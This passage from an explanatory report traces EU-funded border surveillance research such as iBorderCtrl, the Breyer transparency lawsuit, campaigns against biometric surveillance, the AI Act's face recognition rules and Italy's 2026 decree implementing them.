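Breyer sued the agency in March 2019. EU law gives people the right to see documents, but an institution can refuse if disclosure would harm a company's commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest. The dispute in the EU General Court's *Sentenza del Tribunale* (2021) was over the scope of this exception. According to Akkerman, the Commission's lawyer argued that "democratic control of research funding is not necessary".

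Breyer won in part. According to EU Reporter's *Transparency lawsuit against secret EU surveillance research* (2021), the agency had to release general legal and ethical assessments of technologies such as lie detection, but it could withhold assessments of iBorderCtrl's own technology and reports on the project's results. Breyer appealed, arguing that the public interest should prevail, and lost. DeBandt's *Breyer Case* dates the final judgment to 7 September 2023.

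The agency therefore had legal support for much of the redaction that Chiusi's team encountered. His complaint is with a law that lets a developer's commercial interests outweigh the public's interest in knowing whether a publicly funded lie detector works, so AlgorithmWatch wants to make it easier to establish an overriding public interest.

### Migrants as threats, tools for everyone

Some of the projects' documents portray people on the move as a security threat, as Chiusi argues in *The Automated Fortress Europe*. FOLDOUT, a project to detect people hidden by foliage, was justified with the claim that irregular migration was "no longer manageable with existing systems". iBorderCtrl's promoters promised to speed up "law-abiding travellers" and help guards spot "illegal immigrants". But Chiusi goes too far in saying that the projects "constantly" portray people this way, since his own database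 also includes CRiTERIA, a project on risk analysis that takes human rights into account.

He also warns that the technology would affect everyone's rights. Webcam interviews could be used on anyone, not just migrants, and the Polish bank had already used smile-detecting cameras on its staff and customers. iBorderCtrl, however, was meant for people from outside the EU. Minkin and Brandner note that it posed no immediate personal risk to EU citizens, some of whom might support it for that reason. Chiusi is warning about what governments could do with such tools later, and the projects' documents can't show that they will.

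### From research to use

The Commission answers such warnings by saying that research need not lead to products. In 2021 it told Reuters that iBorderCtrl "was not expected to deliver ready-made technologies or products". But a project report that Chiusi's team obtained describes the aim as "to one day move beyond research outcomes and onto real products on the market". AlgorithmWatch calls this a fundamental contradiction, though strictly the two statements are compatible, because a developer can hope to sell something that its funder doesn't expect to be ready. Still, the report shows that the developers had more than basic research in mind.

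Their lie detector seems to have failed commercially. The Manchester researchers had set up a company, Silent Talker, to sell it, but Akkerman found that the company was dissolved in 2022. According to *Automated decision-making and artificial intelligence at European borders* (2024), no lie or emotion detectors were in use at EU borders at the time. AlgorithmWatch suspects that lawmakers left borders out of the AI Act's partial ban on emotion recognition so that authorities could deploy such systems one day, but offers no direct evidence of that motive.

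*The EU Spends Big on Border Tech* (Chiusi, August 2025) reported that the Research Executive Agency held no documents on whether anyone used the projects' results after the projects ended. Grant recipients must make their "best effort" to exploit their results within four years, but the agency told Chiusi it had no legal duty to check. This is weak oversight of hundreds of millions of euros. The lack of records does not show that anyone has deployed the results, and as Chiusi points out, it could just as easily hide failures.

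Chiusi found better evidence that technology from other projects had been used. Researchers traced equipment from the ANDROMEDA and NESTOR projects to the Evros region of Greece. In a Deloitte survey for the Commission, 23% of experienced participants reported that most of their projects had reached the market, while 66% reported that only some had reached it or found another use. Biometric research seems much more likely than lie detection research to lead to products used at borders. Veridos, the German company that coordinated the identity-checking project D4FLY, says some of the resulting products are already in use. Smart-Trust, which ended in 2020, provided the basis for CarMen and PopEye, two projects that run until 2027 and aim to identify travellers without making them stop.

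## The campaign for a ban and what EU law now prohibits

In January 2020 journalists obtained a draft of the European Commission's White Paper on artificial intelligence, a step towards legislation. One option in the draft was to ban face recognition in public places for three to five years while experts worked out how to assess its effects. In the final version, published in February, the Commission promised only a broad debate on when such use might be justified.

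Chiusi called this retreat a lack of political courage. In his 2020 introduction to AlgorithmWatch's report, he argued that the EU cared more about leading the "AI revolution" than about making its products compatible with democracy. He and Kristina Penner wrote in the chapter on the EU that Ursula von der Leyen had promised legislation within 100 days of becoming Commission president and had delivered the White Paper instead. But Chiusi makes the retreat look bigger than it was. In the leaked draft, the Commission had already argued against a moratorium, saying that a moratorium might hold the technology back and that enforcing existing data protection law would be better.

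### Reclaim Your Face

Campaigners then tried to revive the idea of a ban from outside the institutions. EDRi, a network of European digital-rights groups, coordinated the Reclaim Your Face coalition, whose members included Homo Digitalis in Greece and the Hermes Center in Italy. In February 2021 the coalition launched a European citizens' initiative, a formal petition that obliges the Commission to respond, but not to propose a law, if a million EU citizens sign it. AlgorithmWatch and its Swiss sister organisation helped collect signatures. The initiative fell far short of a million, as most citizens' initiatives do.

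AlgorithmWatch's campaign page *Reclaim Your Face*, which has no named author and invited people to sign, repeats passages of Chiusi's introduction almost word for word. Both texts call face recognition the "newest, quickest, and most concerning development" and warn of "a new status quo of pervasive mass surveillance". The page replaces his Belgian and Slovenian examples with Südkreuz and the Hamburg G20 search, and drops the fight against racism from his list of uses. It adds that systems claiming to predict emotions lack a reliable scientific foundation. The page cites the 2020 report as a whole and doesn't mention Chiusi, so the borrowing is not evidence that he worked on the campaign.

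### From the proposal to the final deal

In April 2021 the Commission proposed the AI Act, which would ban police from using live biometric identification in public places, with three exceptions. The campaigners thought the exceptions would make the ban ineffective. AlgorithmWatch's *Members of the European Parliament could protect us from biometric surveillance* summarises an open letter that 53 organisations sent to members of the European Parliament in May 2022. The organisations wanted the ban to cover companies as well as public authorities, and retrospective as well as live identification, with no exceptions. They also called for an end to discriminatory categorisation and asked Parliament to address the risks of emotion recognition "properly".

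The letter covers more than the citizens' initiative, which addressed indiscriminate or arbitrarily targeted uses. The letter's signatories gave examples of persecution in China, Russia, Serbia and Hong Kong, and said that football fans, schoolchildren and visitors to LGBTQ+ bars had already experienced biometric surveillance in Europe.

Parliament accepted most of these demands in June 2023. It voted to ban everyone from using live identification in public places, and to allow retrospective searches only with a court's permission after a serious crime. It also wanted to ban emotion recognition by police and border guards, and at work and in education.

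Magenta (2026) recalls in *EU warns Italy over facial recognition* that several governments wanted more freedom for their police. They regarded security as mainly a national responsibility. Their best argument was that a live search could save a life when someone has kidnapped a child or is about to carry out an attack, since a search of recordings may come too late. This argument is hard to answer in an individual case. But police can search live for a kidnapped child only if they already have the cameras and software, so an exception for rare emergencies gives governments a reason to maintain equipment that they could use for many other purposes.

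Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023 that kept the three exceptions and narrowed one of them. The Commission had wanted to allow live searches for suspects in 32 kinds of crime with a maximum sentence of at least three years. The final law lists 16 kinds and requires a maximum sentence of at least four years.

### What the AI Act prohibits

Under Article 5, police may use live remote identification in publicly accessible places only if it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

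1. To search for missing persons or for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation.
2. To prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to people's lives or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack.
3. To locate or identify someone suspected of one of the listed crimes, which include murder, rape, drug trafficking and armed robbery.

A country that wants to use these exceptions must first pass its own law, which may be stricter than the Act. Police then need permission from a court or an independent authority for each use. In an emergency they can start without it, but they must apply within 24 hours and, if refused, stop and delete the data. These restrictions would rule out routine patrols with a long general watchlist, as in London. But during a permitted search the software still checks every passer-by, which is what the campaigners object to.

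Retrospective identification is legal under much looser conditions. When police search recordings for a suspect, Article 26 requires them to request authorisation beforehand, or without undue delay and at most 48 hours later. It forbids untargeted searches that have no link to a crime, a threat of one or a missing person, but it does not restrict searches to a list of serious crimes. Police also need no authorisation for the first identification of a potential suspect, provided they rely on objective facts directly linked to the offence. This exemption seems to cover one of the most common situations, in which detectives have a picture from the scene and want to identify the person in it.

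| Use | Demand in the 2022 letter | Final AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Live identification by police | Ban without exceptions | Ban with three exceptions |
| Live identification by companies for their own purposes | Ban | No ban, but data protection law applies |
| Retrospective identification | Ban | Legal under conditions |
| Sorting people by biometric data | End discriminatory forms | Ban on inferring traits such as race, religion or sexual orientation, with an exemption for police |
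| Emotion recognition | Address the risks properly | Ban at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Untargeted scraping of face images | No specific demand | Ban |

The ban on scraping is the campaigners' clearest gain. It forbids AI systems that create or expand face recognition databases by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet or surveillance footage, which was the business model of the American company Clearview AI.

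The ban on emotion recognition is narrower than it looks. Under Recital 18, detecting an obvious expression such as a smile doesn't count as emotion recognition unless the software uses it to infer a feeling, so the Polish bank's smile counter might still be legal. At borders, the Act classes lie detectors and emotion recognition as high-risk, which means developers can sell them if they test and document them. A new system like iBorderCtrl would have to be listed in a non-public section of an EU register. Chiusi's team spent years trying to get such information from the EU's research agency, and under the Act journalists can learn little more about the systems that authorities actually use.

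The Act also excludes systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A police force that uses the same cameras in terrorism and theft cases must therefore still follow the rules. But a security service can avoid them by running its own system only for national security, and outsiders would have trouble checking what it does.

The legal scholar Lilian Edwards warned that the Act could weaken existing protections, and there is some support for this in the law. In 2020 AlgorithmWatch noted that some public face recognition might already be illegal without the specific consent of the people scanned, a reading suggested by the Belgian authorities. Under Recital 38, however, the Act's rules on live police searches replace the general rules on biometric data in EU police law. Governments once had to justify each system under a general test of strict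 necessity, but they can now point to a list of permitted uses. On the other hand, that test had not stopped police from experimenting, and the Act leaves countries free to ban live searches completely.

The prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025. The duties for high-risk systems were due to follow in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, which noze's *Italian AI Act decrees* mentions in connection with Italy's new penalties. In its proposal for the package, the Commission said the duties should start by December 2027 at the latest for uses such as biometric identification. They include the authorisation rule for retrospective searches, so for now the EU's main safeguard against misuse of recorded footage depends on national law. Antigone, an Italian civil rights group, argues that the delay makes it even more important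 for Italy not to add its own loopholes.

### Hungary and Germany

The first serious test of the AI Act's limits on face recognition came in March 2025, when Hungary's parliament made it possible to ban Pride marches and allowed police to use face recognition against people who commit petty offences, such as attending a banned march. Live identification for this purpose would clearly violate the Act, because attending a banned march is not on its list of serious crimes. But Hungarian police send still images to a forensic institute for comparison, which the government could describe as retrospective. That description would probably be correct for a search made the next day, and the conditions for retrospective searches were not yet in force.

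Huge crowds marched in Budapest that June despite the ban on the march. The police later announced that they would take no action against participants, so no court had to decide whether the Act protected them. AlgorithmWatch's petition that month demanded a full ban, which would remove the distinction between live and later searches that Hungary could rely on.

In October 2024 Germany's Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments, blocked a law that would have let federal police search the internet for matching faces. The interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt, revived the idea in 2025. AlgorithmWatch argues that police could not legally carry out such a search because it depends on a ready-made database of scraped faces.

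Collecting the facial images seems untargeted because it has to happen before anyone knows whose face the police will want, though the government could argue that the search is targeted because police would be looking for a particular suspect. The government might have a better chance of getting around the ban by paying a foreign company that already has a database. The Act prohibits systems that create or expand such databases but is less clear about searching an existing one.

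### Italy's moratorium and the 2026 decree

Italy had gone further than the EU. In December 2021, after the country's data protection authority objected to live face recognition, parliament suspended the installation and use of face recognition cameras in public places. According to Hermes Center (2026), parliament has since extended the suspension, on a proposal from the opposition politician Riccardo Magi, until it adopts a comprehensive law on the subject. The suspension always had an exception for police, who could use the technology if the data protection authority approved.

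In June 2026 the Italian government sent parliament *Atto del Governo n. 418* (2026), a draft decree to adapt national law to the AI Act. Article 8 allows police to identify people in real time to prevent serious threats and to find missing persons or victims of certain crimes. Under the procedure described in Il Sole 24 Ore's *Facial recognition*, a police chief or another senior officer applies to the public prosecutor, who can authorise a search for up to 15 days and extend it for another 15. The authorisation must name the area and the people sought, and the police may compare faces only with a database made for that purpose.

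Article 10 was more controversial. It lets police use face recognition on footage from existing cameras after a crime, to identify people already under suspicion. But the draft also allowed them to collect the biometric data of everyone at sensitive places or events, such as squares and stadiums, and keep it for seven days in case someone committed a crime. The opposition protested outside the prime minister's office against an "Italian Big Brother". The data protection authority found the definition of these places too broad and wanted the decree to state explicitly that any analysis must come after a crime.

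In late July a Commission spokesperson warned that the Act prohibits live identification in public places, with strictly limited exceptions. The Italian government answered that it would continue to respect EU law, according to Sky TG24's *Riconoscimento facciale, il governo approva il decreto. Cosa cambia* (2026). The argument over Article 10 continued because the government maintained that recognition would only happen later. Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, told Magenta's outlet that the draft went against the "spirit" of European legislation.

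Filiberto Brozzetti, who teaches AI and data law at Luiss university in Rome, defended the draft in Il Foglio's *There are no concerns for democracy regarding AI-powered facial recognition* (2026). He argued that an image is not biometric data until software turns it into a template, and that the police would create templates only for suspects after a crime, with a prosecutor's permission and a log of every access. He also thought seven days was reasonable. His support for the draft depended on the government following the data protection authority's recommendations.

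Brozzetti is right about the legal definition. EU law treats a photograph as biometric data only when someone processes it by technical means that allow identification. But the police can make a template from a stored image at any time during those seven days, so people's protection depends on the rules for access. Padella (2026) argues in *AI Act all'italiana* that the government evades the ban on mass surveillance by collecting everyone's face in advance and postponing the recognition. That is a good objection to the policy, but it doesn't prove a breach of the Act, because keeping ordinary video for a week differs from building a face recognition database from it.

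The cabinet approved the decree on 4 August with changes that partly meet these objections. *Riconoscimento facciale e intelligenza artificiale, più garanzie. Tutto il decreto* (Vinciguerra, 2026) reports that police can store images from squares, stadiums and demonstrations but can't process them biometrically until a crime has occurred. They may then confirm the identity of an existing suspect, but not search large archives to find one.

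Il Post's *È stato approvato il decreto sul riconoscimento facciale, con qualche modifica* (2026) points out that the deputy justice minister, Francesco Paolo Sisto, said prosecutors and judges would both have a role in supervision but did not explain how they would divide it. In the August text, the prosecutor still decided on live searches under Article 8. This is a weak point, because a prosecutor represents one side in a trial. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in an Estonian case about phone records, that a prosecutor who directs an investigation is not independent enough to authorise access to such data. Italian prosecutors belong to the judiciary, so the government can argue that they satisfy the AI Act, but a defence lawyer would have a respectable case against that.

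The rule on deletion also had a gap. If police run a live search without permission, they must delete the data, except for data "lawfully obtained on another legal basis". The data protection authority had asked the government in July to define this exception by law, but Il Sole 24 Ore found that the August text still didn't do so.

The decree became law as Legislative Decree 160 of 9 September 2026 and took effect on 30 September, according to NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026). Studio Cataldi's *IA*, a legal summary of the final decree, states that live searches can also cover suspects in crimes on the EU's list and, in some cases, fugitives. Because its rules on face recognition concern the police, it is doubtful whether the decree counts as the comprehensive law that would end the moratorium for shops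 and town councils.

Studio Cataldi also reports that at some places and events the police may link images of faces to the personal details on people's tickets. They must delete the data after seven days and can use face recognition only after a crime. For a week after a football match, they could therefore have a face and a name for almost everyone in the stadium. The 2020 plan to catch racist fans lacked such a database. If a camera now films an unknown supporter shouting abuse, whether the police can use face recognition to identify that person will depend largely on whether the courts regard someone not yet identified as "already under suspicion".
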